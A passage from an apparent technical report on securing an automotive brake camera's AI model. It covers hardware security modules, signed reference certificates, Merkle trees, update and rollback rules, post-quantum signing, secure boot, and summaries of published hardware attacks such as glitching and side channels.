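All the options so far store a key, which an attacker with enough equipment may be able to read from a chip that is switched off. A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing a key by deriving one from tiny differences left by manufacturing. The usual kind uses ordinary SRAM. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on slight mismatches between its transistors. Most cells settle the same way each time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip, so the device can rebuild the same key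 at every start and store nothing secret in between.

Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026) review this research in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*. They favour PUFs, alone or combined with other hardware, for large numbers of cheap devices, partly because most chips already contain the SRAM. They also report that temperature, voltage and ageing make some cells settle to different values. A key with one wrong bit is useless, so a practical design needs error correction. Cars are a demanding setting. NXP rates some of its S32K3 chips for air temperatures from −40 °C to 125 °C, and a car may stay on the road for 15 years. One study in the review found that most cells were stable across a wide temperature range. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether they stay stable as they age.

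A PUF produces a key but can't store a digest or count versions. The camera could use the key to compute MACs over digests stored in ordinary flash, but it would still need a counter elsewhere to reject an old set of digests whose MAC is still valid. PUFs work better as a source of keys for another security block, and chipmakers already offer them in this role. Microchip's *Key Management* lists PUF hardware as one of three ways to generate an elliptic-curve key for a chip with 256 key slots.

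| Option | Protected storage | Verifies public-key signatures | Physical protection | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHE | 3 to 10 general keys of 16 bytes | No | None required | Very low |
| EVITA light | Optional | No | Varies by maker | Low |
| EVITA medium | About 512 KB | Yes, in software | Varies by maker | Moderate |
| EVITA full | About 512 KB | Yes, quickly | Varies by maker | Higher |
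| TPM | A few KB | Yes, slowly | Good, but exposed link | Usually an extra chip |
| Secure element | About 1 KB to tens of KB | Usually | Best | Extra chip |
| TrustZone | None of its own | Yes, in software | Little | Low if the processor has it |
| PUF | None; produces a key | No | No stored key to read | Low |

A medium or full vehicle HSM seems best for the brake camera because it can verify the manufacturer's signature, store the digests and count versions without a second chip. If the camera's processor also has TrustZone, the code that hashes the weights can run on the secure side and pass the hash to the HSM.

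### Why the model stays outside

The camera's 25 MB model is about 48 times the size of the 512 KB that Apvrille and colleagues suggest for an HSM, and more than 150,000 times the size of SHE's ten general slots combined. It would not fit in the ordinary flash of many vehicle chips either. Infineon's *AURIX™ TC3x C4C variants* (2025) lists 6 MB of program flash for one chip with an HSM. The largest chip in that family has 16 MB, and the largest in the S32K3 range has 12 MB. The camera will need a larger processor, with separate memory chips to hold the model's weights.

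The items the camera needs to check the model are much smaller than the model itself. Suppose it keeps one 32-byte digest each for the model, the settings file, the inference code, its libraries and the monitor settings, which takes 160 bytes. A digest of the manufacturer's public key adds 32 bytes and a version counter adds 8, for a total of 200 bytes, while the model is 125,000 times larger.

The list of digests grows if the camera checks the model piece by piece. A 25 MB model divided into 4 KB blocks has 6,104 digests, which take up 195 KB. A medium HSM could hold them, but a TPM and most secure elements could not. The usual solution is to store the list outside the secure hardware, hash it and protect only the resulting 32 bytes.

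Keeping the model outside means that something has to read all of it for every full check, so speed matters as well as storage. NXP's *S32K3xx Data Sheet* (2025) gives typical times for the HSM to verify 64 KB and 1,024 KB of memory at 48 MHz. Extending those figures in a straight line gives an estimate for 25 MB:

| Method | 1,024 KB | 25 MB (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 digest | 22.73 ms | 0.54 s |
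| RSA signature, 2,048 bits | 52.15 ms | 0.57 s |
| Elliptic-curve signature, 521 bits | 147.53 ms | 0.66 s |
| AES-GMAC | 46.8 ms | 1.1 s |
| AES-CMAC, the type SHE uses | 176 ms | 4.2 s |

Verifying a signature on a large file takes hardly longer than computing its digest, because the HSM performs the slow public-key step only once, on the digest. The choice of MAC makes a much bigger difference, since a camera using AES-CMAC would need over four seconds to check its model, nearly eight times as long as with SHA-256. The S32K3 can't store a model this large, and external memory may be slower to read, so these times are useful for comparing methods but don't predict how long the camera would take.

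### What goes where

What belongs inside the HSM depends on what an attacker could do with it. Some items must stay secret, while others can be public as long as nobody can change them. The model's weights are too big to store there.

Secret keys should never leave the HSM. For the camera, these are the key for its messages to the brakes, any private key it uses for attestation, and the key for decrypting the model if the manufacturer encrypts it. Malicious software might still use a key through the HSM, but only until the owner removes the software or the HSM disables the key, whereas a thief could keep using a copied key. The security guidance for Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source operating system for cars, requires that an HSM secure the keys and that a controller never expose an unencrypted key in working memory.

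The root public key, the approved digests and the version counter can all be public, but it must be impossible to change them without an authorised update. Such an update can follow Automotive Grade Linux's rule for certificates, which lets the system accept a change only if a certificate it already holds, or one higher in the chain of trust, authenticates the source. The root key does not normally change, so the factory can burn its digest into fuses.

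Trusted Firmware-M describes a way to detect tampering with burn-once memory, where a bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The chip stores the number of zeros in each key alongside it and recounts them at every start. If a 256-bit key contains 130 zeros and an attacker burns one more bit, the stored count has to fall to 129 to match. Burning bits in a binary number can only make it larger, so the attacker can't fix the count. Arm's engine uses this method for secret keys, but it would work equally well for a digest of the root public key.

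A medium or full HSM could store small, critical settings. The camera's 4 KB settings file would take up less than 1% of 512 KB. This would protect the original in storage and give the camera a good copy to restore, but the inference code has to use the detection threshold in working memory, where an attacker could still change the copy. Storing a 32-byte digest instead gives almost the same protection, although the camera can't restore the settings from it. Storing the settings themselves makes most sense for values that the camera writes, such as the calibration after a windscreen replacement, because the manufacturer can't sign those in advance.

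The weights stay outside the security hardware, and the camera relies on their digest to detect changes. Encrypting the weights is optional. Encryption hides the model from competitors but does not by itself reveal changes. In some common modes, flipping a bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted one, so an attacker who knew where a weight was stored could change its value from 5 to −123 without the key. Modes that add a MAC to the encrypted data, such as AES-GCM, detect this.

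### Government advice

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which supports this division. It recommends making a hash and an encrypted copy of every release of a model and archiving them in a tamper-proof place. It also recommends storing the hashes, the encryption keys or both in a secure vault or HSM, so that nobody can get the keys and the encrypted model from the same location. Finally, it advises using signatures and checksums to confirm each file's origin and integrity, and monitoring configuration settings for unauthorised changes.

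The advice is for organisations that run other people's models on their own premises or in a private cloud. There, an HSM is a rack-mounted box or a cloud service with plenty of storage, and the agencies list it as one option for storing the weights. Storing the weights in the HSM isn't practical in a vehicle chip. The camera's manufacturer could follow the advice almost exactly on the servers where it archives each release. In the car, the useful part is keeping the reference separate from the model, so that rewriting the flash memory doesn't change both.

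The NSA recommends that operators be able to return quickly to the last good version when an update causes trouble. This needs care in a car, because an attacker could also reinstall an old model to exploit its flaws. In a data centre, an administrator can approve the rollback, but a parked car has only its version counter to prevent misuse. The manufacturer would therefore do better to sign the older model again as a new release with a higher version number.

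In May 2025, the NSA and several of the same partners issued further guidance on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems. It recommends hashes to detect altered data and digital signatures to authenticate revisions. This strengthens the case for signing training records, but the guidance is again written for organisations that manage data, not for designers of embedded chips.

### Voltage glitching: the Tesla computer

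Every type of protected hardware described here has had failures. For the brake camera, the most relevant happened in a car.

*Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the AMD processor in Tesla's infotainment system using voltage glitching, which briefly changes a chip's supply voltage. Werling told TechCrunch that the processor "has a hiccup, skips an instruction and accepts our manipulated code" (quoted in Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*). The attack let the researchers change the system's files and temporarily switch on features that Tesla charges for. They considered it hard for Tesla to mitigate because the weakness is in the hardware.

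The same researchers then attacked Autopilot, the separate computer that runs Tesla's driver-assistance models, and presented the results in December 2023 at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. According to the abstract of their talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat*, glitching gave them root privileges, or full control of the operating system. They could extract any code and user data, along with several cryptographic keys. According to the description of a CCC recording, one key was unique to that computer, which uses it to identify itself to Tesla's servers. The researchers needed physical access to the circuit board, and press accounts put the cost of their tools at about €600.

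This result applies almost directly to the brake camera. Autopilot is an embedded computer that uses neural networks to interpret camera images, and the system diagram in *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, includes the network that carries steering and braking messages. The abstract reports stolen data and keys but no altered driving model. Still, an attacker with root privileges could probably replace the weights after the start-up check, unless a separate HSM or TEE repeated the check.

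The attacker has to take apart every car they want to control, which makes the low price of the tools less alarming. The stolen key identifies a single computer, so a thief could impersonate only that car, whereas a shared MAC key would let them impersonate the whole fleet. An attacker could also use the glitched chip to find software bugs they can exploit remotely, which is a good reason not to rely on keeping the code secret.

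According to CCC, the security that hides Tesla's models from competitors also keeps outsiders from accessing camera recordings that could help them investigate crashes. A manufacturer could reduce this problem by using separate keys for crash records and the model.

### Side channels: the Infineon secure elements

A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as its duration, power consumption or radio emissions, that reveals something about the key. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on secure elements from Infineon. When these chips computed an elliptic-curve signature, one step took slightly longer for some secret values than for others. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a probe and worked out the private key from these timing differences. His main demonstration was on a YubiKey, a small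 device for logging in to websites.

The attack requires a few minutes with the opened device and about $11,000 of equipment. The weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations. Infineon developed a fix for its cryptographic library, and Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own library in new devices. Owners could not update YubiKeys already sold.

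How much this matters for the camera depends on the key. The camera verifies the manufacturer's signature with a public key, so an attacker would gain nothing of value even from a perfect recording of that computation. If the camera signs attestations with a private key on an affected chip, an attacker could extract the key and forge reports from that camera. The worst case would be a vulnerable chip that signs releases at the factory, because its key can approve a model for every car. Infineon also sells TPMs and vehicle security chips, so a designer has to check which version of the library each one contains.

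### Memory-bus attacks on server TEEs

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in servers. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt data in memory, but the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker with access to the memory bus can therefore recognise repeated values or restore old ones.

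Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and partners, used a board costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses on DDR4 servers, and broke the protection of both SGX and SEV-SNP. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded DDR4 traffic and recovered an SGX attestation key. TEE.fail, by largely the same researchers as WireTap, extended the approach to DDR5 and to TDX. WireTap and TEE.fail each used equipment costing less than $1,000. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can produce a valid report for a computer that has no working protection. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop such physical attacks.

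The security of the proposal to check large models inside a TDX virtual machine therefore depends on who has physical access to the server. The check still protects against malicious software, but a data-centre employee who can open the server could defeat it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of protected hardware for data-centre AI chips, lists resistance to physical tampering as an open challenge, particularly when the attacker may be a state.

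The interposers would be hard to use in a car. Server memory comes on removable modules, whereas makers usually solder a car's memory to the board or stack it on the processor, so attaching an interposer would be delicate work. An attacker who managed it might have an easier time afterwards, though, because many embedded processors do not encrypt external memory. A microcontroller that keeps its model in on-chip flash has no external memory bus to attack.

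### Firmware bugs

An HSM also runs software, and bugs in that software can let an attacker bypass the hardware's protection without physical tampering. In 2019, researchers from Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, showed they could take control of a data-centre HSM over its normal interface, extract its secrets and install altered firmware that survived a reset. The manufacturer issued an update. In 2023, the security company Quarkslab reported two memory errors in the reference code that many TPM makers build on. An ordinary program could trigger either error by sending a malformed command.

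These bugs apply to embedded devices more readily than the interposers do, because an attacker who has broken into the main processor can send commands to the HSM remotely. SHE is small enough to build entirely as fixed logic, which leaves little room for programming errors. However, any mistake in that logic stays for the life of the car. NXP's comparison lists firmware updates for the S32K3's HSM and none for the older SHE-type block. Updates let the manufacturer fix a bug in cars already on the road, but the HSM then has to verify its own new firmware as carefully as it verifies the model.

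## Signing a model release and keeping its reference current

The HSM in the camera can protect 200 bytes of digests and counters for years, but they are useful only if they are correct. Whether they are correct depends on what the manufacturer does between approving a model and installing it in a car, and on how it later replaces the model.

### From tested model to signed release

A trained model is altered before it runs in the car. Training usually produces 32-bit weights, so the camera's 25 million weights start out as a 100 MB file. A quantiser converts the weights to 8-bit integers, and a compiler rearranges the result for the camera's processor, often merging layers. Each step produces a new file with a new digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, therefore calls for a new signature after quantisation, fine-tuning or any other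 step that alters a model.

For the brake camera, the work could go like this:

1. Engineers build the final model, settings, inference code, libraries and monitor settings, and make the files read-only. They don't rebuild them later, because some compilers produce slightly different bytes each time.
2. They test exactly these files on the camera's own hardware. Accuracy figures for the 32-bit model don't count. The NSA and its partners recommend a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before an operator deploys a new version.
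3. Two people compute the digests on separate computers and compare them.
4. One of them writes the reference certificate.
5. Both take it to an offline HSM, which has no network connection, and sign it there.
6. The manufacturer copies the files and the signed certificate to its update server.

The certificate is small enough to carry to the HSM on any memory stick. The agencies recommend two-person control for access to model weights. The same control makes at least as much sense for signing, because one wrong signature could affect every car.

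An offline HSM protects the key, but it will still sign a bad file. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders altered network-management software while the company was building it. The company then signed the altered version and sent it to thousands of customers. The attackers didn't need to steal a signing key, although the Coalition for Secure AI cites the case as an example of leaked keys. A better defence is to have a second team build the release on separate computers and compare the digests. This works only if the compiler gives the same output every time.

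A supplier should sign its model as soon as training ends. The Coalition points out that an insider could otherwise alter the model before publication. The manufacturer checks the supplier's signature, quantises and compiles the model, and signs the result with its own key, so the camera needs to check only the manufacturer's signature.

### What the reference certificate contains

No standard defines a reference certificate for a brake camera, but a reasonable one might have these fields:

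| Field | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Release number | 14 | An old release that passes for a new one |
| Lowest accepted release | 12 | Return to a release with a known flaw |
| Model | 25,000,000 bytes, with digest | Changed weights, scales or biases |
| Settings | 4 KB, with digest | Changed threshold or labels |
| Calibration limits | Camera height 1.2 to 1.5 m | False distances |
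| Inference code and libraries | Two digests | Changed calculations |
| Monitor settings | Digest | Checks that run too rarely |
| Hardware | Maker, camera type B, board revision 3 or 4 | A model for a different lens or processor |
| Vehicles | Two named car models | A model for a different windscreen or braking system |
| Operating conditions | 10 to 130 km/h | Use outside the tested range |
| Approval record | Digest of test and training records | Disputes about what the manufacturer tested |
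| Issuer and key | Manufacturer, release key 3 | Signatures from the wrong source |
| Dates | Issue date; last date for installation | Installation of stale releases |
| Signature | Over all the fields above | Changes to the certificate itself |

The six digests take up 192 bytes, and the whole certificate should fit in 1 KB with an elliptic-curve signature. The calibration field contains limits rather than a digest because each car has its own values.

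A limit on operating conditions works only if something in the car can enforce it. The brake controller already has the car's speed, so it can ignore the camera above 130 km/h. A rule such as "not in heavy rain" would need a rain sensor and a definition of "heavy".

The camera can't check whether the approval record is true, but investigators could use the record after a crash. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) describes a more demanding version. The developer stores the digests of the training data along with the training settings and intermediate weights, and an inspector repeats the training to see whether it produces the same model. Repeating all of the training takes a lot of computation, so the inspector can repeat a random sample of stretches. If an attacker has falsified 5 stretches out of 2,500 and the inspector repeats 50, the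 attacker escapes detection about 90% of the time, so such a record would be more useful for tracing a known problem than for discovering one.

### One signature for all the parts

Suppose release 13 of the camera's model gives a pedestrian at dusk a score of 0.6, and the engineers set the detection threshold at 0.5. They then retrain the model to produce release 14, which finds more people at dusk but generally gives lower scores. The same pedestrian now scores 0.4, so the engineers lower the threshold to 0.3, and the model still detects the pedestrian.

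Suppose the driver switches off the ignition halfway through the update, after the camera has replaced the model but not the settings. The new model gives the pedestrian a score of 0.4, but the old threshold is 0.5, so the camera discards the detection. Both files are genuine, so if the manufacturer signed them separately, both signatures are valid and the camera passes its integrity check. An attacker who kept copies of both releases could create the same mixture on purpose, without any key.

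If the model, settings and code are signed separately, ten releases give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations with valid signatures, of which the manufacturer has tested ten. The recipient also has to fetch more files and carry out more checks. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a single signed manifest, or list of digests, for the whole collection.

The drawback is that every change to any part requires a new certificate. If the code supplier fixes a bug, the manufacturer has to test the new code with the current model and sign the combination. The car doesn't have to download the model again, though, because the model's digest hasn't changed.

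### Checking one block with a Merkle tree

With a single digest, the camera has to check all 25 MB of the model at once. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, lets it check a small piece on its own and still takes only 32 bytes of protected storage.

Take a file with four blocks, whose digests are h0, h1, h2 and h3. The manufacturer joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then hashes the two results:

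root = H( H(h0 ‖ h1) ‖ H(h2 ‖ h3) )

To check the third block, the camera computes h2 from the block. It also needs h3 and H(h0 ‖ h1), which can come from ordinary memory. It combines h2 with h3, combines the result with H(h0 ‖ h1), and compares the outcome with the root. If someone has altered the block or either of the supplied digests, the outcome won't match the root.

For the camera's model, the arithmetic is:

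- Blocks: 25,000,000 ÷ 4,096 = 6,103.5, so there are 6,104 blocks. The last one contains only 2,112 bytes.
- Block digests, or leaves: 6,104 × 32 = 195,328 bytes, or about 195 KB.
- Levels: halving 6,104 repeatedly, and rounding up, gives 3,052, 1,526, 763, 382, 191, 96, 48, 24, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1. That is 13 steps.
- Proof for any block: one supplied digest per step, or 13 × 32 = 416 bytes.
- Root: 32 bytes.

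If a level has an odd number of digests, the manufacturer adds a fixed filler value to complete the last pair. The full tree takes up about 390 KB of ordinary memory, or 1.6% of the model's size.

Checking one block takes 91 of SHA-256's 64-byte rounds, with 65 for the block itself and two for each of the 13 steps. Hashing the whole model takes 390,626 rounds, or roughly 4,300 times as many.

With a plain list of digests in ordinary memory, the camera would have to hash the whole list each time it checked a block, which takes another 3,053 rounds. If the list fits inside the HSM, a tree offers little benefit.

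The certificate should state the size of the file and of the blocks, and the camera should work out from the block's position whether each supplied digest goes on the left or the right. Otherwise an attacker could present a genuine block from elsewhere in the model. Before hashing, the manufacturer should put one byte in front of each block and a different byte in front of each pair of digests, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a block of weights.

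Berghoff proposed the tree for training records, with a signature on the root, but the method works for any large file.

### Preparing the camera at the factory

The camera can verify a certificate only if it already has a public key it trusts. A sensible arrangement is for a root key to sign a short list of release keys, perhaps once a year, and for a release key to sign the certificates. The manufacturer can then replace a release key without changing the cars' hardware.

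At the factory, the production line would:

1. burn a digest of the root public key into the camera's fuses
2. have the HSM generate a private device key and export only the matching public key
3. sign a public-key certificate that links this public key to the camera's serial number
4. install the current release and set the version counter
5. send the camera a random number and check its signed reply
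6. close the debug port.

Closing the port comes last because technicians may need it for the other steps. The root private key never has to be in the factory, which matters if a contractor runs the production line.

A dishonest worker could still burn in the digest of a different root key, and every camera from that line would then accept the worker's models. A second station under separate control can catch this by reading the digest back and comparing it with the expected value.

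The camera also needs a MAC key that it shares with the brake controller. The two parts usually come from different factories, so the carmaker would install this key when it assembles the car. A workshop that later replaces the camera has to repeat this step, and the manufacturer's server should authorise it. Otherwise, a thief could fit their own camera and give it a valid key.

### Formats that already exist

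A manufacturer doesn't have to invent its own file format. Three existing ones cover different parts of the work.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that lists every file in a model with its digest and puts one signature over the list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so it works with any model format. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI.

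Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the reference tool for OMS, can sign with a key in an HSM and hash large files in pieces. It was still labeled "alpha" in October 2025. The signed statement has a place for extra information such as a model card, but the tool did not yet use it. The manufacturer could instead list the release number, hardware and operating conditions in a small text file in the model's folder. The signature would then cover them, but the camera would need its own code to enforce them.

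The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has an update format for small devices called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). A SUIT manifest contains both digests and simple commands, such as "copy this file" and "compare this digest". *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) sets out the order of the device's steps. The device verifies the manifest's signature before it reads anything else, so that an attacker can't exploit bugs in the code that interprets the manifest. It then checks that the manifest applies to its manufacturer and device class, fetches the files, installs them and verifies them.

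SUIT also addresses the case of the pedestrian at dusk. A designer can declare that the model, settings and code belong to one set, and the device should then check that a single update supplies a digest and a file for every member. *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Brown and Takayama, 2025) lists machine-learning models among the files that a manufacturer can encrypt.

The remaining format is for a computer that checks another device's attestation. In the IETF's attestation architecture, RFC 9334, an attester reports on itself, a verifier compares the report with reference values, and a relying party acts on the result. The camera would be the attester and the brake controller the relying party. Either the brake controller or a central computer in the car could be the verifier.

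RFC 9334 defines these roles but not a file format for the reference values. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines one, known as CoRIM. It lets each supplier provide the values for its own component, which suits a camera with firmware from one company and a model from another, though someone still has to approve the combination. CoRIM can also include test results, set a minimum security version and describe states that a device should not be in, such as running a withdrawn model.

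| | OMS | SUIT | CoRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Passing models between organisations | Updating and starting small devices | Judging attestation reports |
| Version check | None built in | Sequence number | Minimum security version |
| Hardware check | None built in | Maker and device class | Device class or individual device |
| Status | Published in June 2025; in use | Approved; awaiting publication in July 2026 | Draft in working-group last call |

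SUIT has been close to publication for some time. The IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* page from July 2026 lists the manifest in the publication queue, marked as blocked. An extension that gives manufacturers more control over when devices install updates was still under review. Moran and Takayama (2026) revised it later that month in *Update Management Extensions for Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) Manifests*. Designers who adopt either document now can expect small changes.

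The brake camera's manufacturer could reasonably use all three. Its model supplier would deliver the model with an OMS signature. The manufacturer would check that signature on its own computers, compile the model and send the release to cars with a SUIT manifest. CoRIM would be worth adding only if another computer checks the camera's attestation. OMS alone is a poor fit for the car because the camera needs to check the version and hardware before it installs anything. The Coalition for Secure AI lists signing for edge devices, which run models locally, as an area for further research.

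### Updates and the way back

The camera can store two complete releases, which takes about 50 MB. It writes release 14 into the unused half of its storage, verifies every digest and only then switches over. If the power fails during the download, release 13 is still intact. Switching the model, settings and code together also prevents the kind of half-finished update that made the camera fail to detect the pedestrian.

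To block rollback, the camera accepts a release only if n ≥ c, where n is the release number in the certificate and c is the camera's protected counter. Deciding when to raise c is difficult. If the camera raises c to 14 as soon as the download ends and the new model then crashes, the camera can no longer accept release 13 and the car has no working model. If it never raises c, an attacker can reinstall release 13 at any time.

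The "lowest accepted release" field separates the two decisions. The camera first runs release 14 for a trial period, say the first ten starts without an error, and then sets c to the value in that field. If release 14 only improves accuracy a little, the field could be set to 12, and the car would keep release 13 as a backup. If release 13 has a dangerous flaw, such as missing cyclists, the field would be set to 14. The car would then have no older model to return to and would have to switch off automatic braking if release 14 failed, which is inconvenient but better than using the flawed model.

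The rule matters because of how SUIT handles failures. According to Moran and colleagues, a device must choose the newest valid manifest, but if that one fails, for reasons such as a missing file or a crash, it may try the next newest. An attacker who can delete release 14 from the camera's storage could therefore force the camera back to release 13, unless the counter prevents this. The draft leaves the exact rollback rule to the designer, and allows a trusted execution environment to require a new installation instead.

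If the manufacturer itself wants the older model back, it can re-sign the old weights as release 15, but it must first test them with the current code and settings. Release 13's weights with release 14's threshold of 0.3 would probably produce more false alarms, and braking for no reason on a motorway is dangerous too.

### Cars that are offline or don't know the time

A counter can't help a car that has not received notice of the newer release. Someone who blocks the car's connection can keep it on release 13 indefinitely. The same can happen without an attacker if the owner parks in an underground garage with no signal and never takes the car to a workshop.

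An expiry date can solve this only if the device knows the current time. SUIT's "Use Before" command compares a deadline with the device's clock, but many controllers lose the time when someone disconnects the battery, and an attacker may be able to fake the satellite or mobile signal that resets it. The HSM can at least store the latest date found in a validly signed certificate. If the camera installed a release dated 1 October 2026, a clock that reads 2020 is clearly wrong. This stops an attacker from turning the clock back further, but not from holding it at 1 October. To get the current time, the camera can send a random number to the manufacturer's server and receive a signed reply that contains the number and the time, but an offline car can't do this.

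Certificate expiry can also do harm. Suppose a certificate is valid for six months and the car spends eight months in storage. If the camera then refuses to run, the driver loses automatic braking, although the model is just as good as it was before storage. The example certificate therefore has a last date for installation but none for use. After that date, the camera would keep running an installed release, and the car could show a reminder to connect to the internet or visit a workshop.

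The manufacturer can withdraw a release by raising the lowest accepted release number in the next certificate, which also withdraws every older release. To withdraw release 14 but keep release 13 in use, the manufacturer would instead send a signed list of withdrawn digests, at 32 bytes each. The list needs its own counter, or an attacker could replay an earlier list with fewer entries. A car that stays offline receives neither the certificate nor the list, so for a serious flaw the manufacturer would have to fall back on letters to owners and a recall.

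### Stolen signing keys

Someone who steals release key 3 can sign any model for any camera that trusts that key. To stop this, the manufacturer takes the root key out of storage and signs a new list of release keys without key 3. A camera that receives the list rejects the thief's models. It also rejects genuine releases that carry only key 3's signature, so the manufacturer has to re-sign those with a new key and deliver the new certificates before sending the list.

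A thief could also sign a release with a very high number, such as 4,294,967,295, the highest that fits in 32 bits. If a camera installs it and raises its counter, no genuine release will be high enough to install, because a protected counter can't go back down. The camera should therefore refuse a release number or minimum more than, say, 100 above its current counter.

Sigstore, a free signing service for software, tries to avoid long-lived keys. The signer logs in, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs. The service records the event in a public log that nobody can edit, and the account's owner can watch the log for signatures they didn't make. This works well for a model supplier signing its deliveries, but less well for the camera, which would have to check more data and trust more outside organisations. A manufacturer could keep a private log for its own HSM, but the log will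 reveal a thief's signature only if the cars refuse releases that aren't in it.

Moran and colleagues observe that when the author signs the update, an attacker who takes over a server can do no worse than block it. Uptane, an update framework for vehicles, deals with the harder case in which the attacker also has one of the keys. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute introduced it in 2017. It uses two collections of signed records:

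- The image repository lists every approved file. Staff sign its records with offline keys.
- The director repository tells each car which files to install. It has to answer many cars at any hour, so its key is on a server.

A controller that carries out full verification installs a file only if both repositories list the same digest for it. An attacker who takes over the director can't approve a new model, but can offer a car genuine files that don't belong together. A reference certificate that covers all the parts would stop the camera from accepting that combination.

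Uptane also has a simpler mode, in which controllers with little memory check only the director's signature. The brake camera should use full verification, since a stolen director key could otherwise be enough to install any model. For the most important keys, Uptane allows a threshold, such as signatures from three of five keys, so that stealing one key isn't enough. The carmaker would need five HSMs held by different people, which is practical for a key used once a year.

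### Signatures that outlast quantum computers

A camera designed in 2026 might go into new cars until 2033, and the last of those cars might stay on the road until 2048. If a large quantum computer exists by then, its owner could work out the manufacturer's private key from the public key and use it to sign models. The SHA-256 digests would probably remain secure.

Post-quantum replacements exist, but their signatures and keys are much larger. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) compares the usual elliptic-curve signature, ECDSA P-256, with ML-DSA, one of the standards that the US government approved in 2024. An ECDSA signature is 70 to 72 bytes and its public key is 65 bytes. At the middle security level, an ML-DSA signature is 3,309 bytes and its public key is 1,952 bytes. The camera's certificate would grow from under 1 KB to about 4 KB, which is negligible compared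 with a 25 MB model. The larger public key doesn't need more fuses, because the fuses store only its 32-byte digest.

LMS is an older alternative whose security depends only on a hash function. Each signature uses up a one-time key, and anyone who sees two different signatures from the same one-time key may be able to forge more. A manufacturer that signs a few releases a year won't run out of keys, but restoring an HSM from last month's backup is dangerous because the HSM could reuse keys it has used since then.

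Signing tools are only starting to support post-quantum algorithms. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) explains that Sigstore had deliberately fixed ECDSA P-256 in most of its software. Trail of Bits has now made the algorithm selectable and written implementations of LMS and ML-DSA. The HSM option in Sigstore's model-signing 1.1.1 accepts only three elliptic-curve key types, so a supplier that wants a post-quantum OMS signature from an HSM would need a different tool or a later version.

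During the changeover, the manufacturer could put both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature on each certificate, and SUIT allows more than one. The camera should require both signatures to be valid, because if it accepts either one alone, an attacker only has to forge the weaker one.

The most urgent decision is which chip to use, because its start-up code is in read-only memory and can't be changed after the chip leaves the factory. If that code can verify only ECDSA, a future attacker could forge a signature on the next start-up program and use it to skip the model check, even if the model's own signature is strong. A manufacturer can update the camera software that loads after this code to add ML-DSA, but it has to choose a chip with post-quantum start-up checks before it builds the first car.

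## Checking the model at start-up

Once the camera has a signed release in storage and the digest of the manufacturer's root key in its fuses, it can check its model every time the car starts. It also has to check the program that does the checking, because an altered program could skip the comparison and report success. The camera therefore begins with a small piece of code that nobody can change, and each stage verifies the next before running it, forming a chain of trust.

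### From power-on to the first braking message

The chipmaker Renesas lists three common places for the code that runs first: read-only memory, flash memory that the factory writes once and then locks, and a separate security core with its own protected memory. NXP's S32K3 chips use a security core, which starts first and holds the main processors in reset until it has checked their software.

In the brake camera, the whole sequence could go like this:

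1. The boot code verifies the bootloader, a small program that loads everything else.
2. The bootloader verifies the operating system and the code that runs in the TEE.
3. The HSM verifies the signature on the reference certificate. It also checks that the release number isn't below its counter and that the certificate covers this camera and this car.
4. The TEE hashes the inference code and its libraries, and the HSM compares the results with the certificate. The certificate has to come first because it lists these digests.
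5. The TEE and HSM do the same for the settings file and the monitor settings, and check that the calibration values are within the permitted limits.
6. The TEE copies the weights into protected memory and hashes the copy, and the HSM compares the digest.
7. The HSM unlocks the key for messages to the brakes.

The brake controller ignores any message without a valid MAC, so the camera's first message after step 7 is the first output that can affect the car.

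Each stage has to check more than the next stage's main program. *Prevention of Controller Area Network (CAN) Attacks on Electric Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) divides a boot stage into a part that computes and compares digests, a part that stores the reference values and keys, and a part that responds to a failure. The previous stage should verify all three, because an attacker could otherwise change the response from "stop" to "continue" without altering the comparison.

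NXP also guards against a designer checking one program and starting a different one. The address where a processor begins must lie inside a region that the HSM has just verified, or the HSM treats the check as failed.

The hardware also has to keep the keys away from software that hasn't passed a check. In *Design and Evaluation of Hardware Security Module on RISC-V for Automotive*, Fedai (2026) simulated the first step in the boot chain, in which read-only code verifies the bootloader. In one version, software reached the HSM through ordinary memory addresses. The simulated processor didn't enforce memory protection, so untrusted software could have read the key. Fedai then put the key behind a special processor instruction.

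### Blocking or recording

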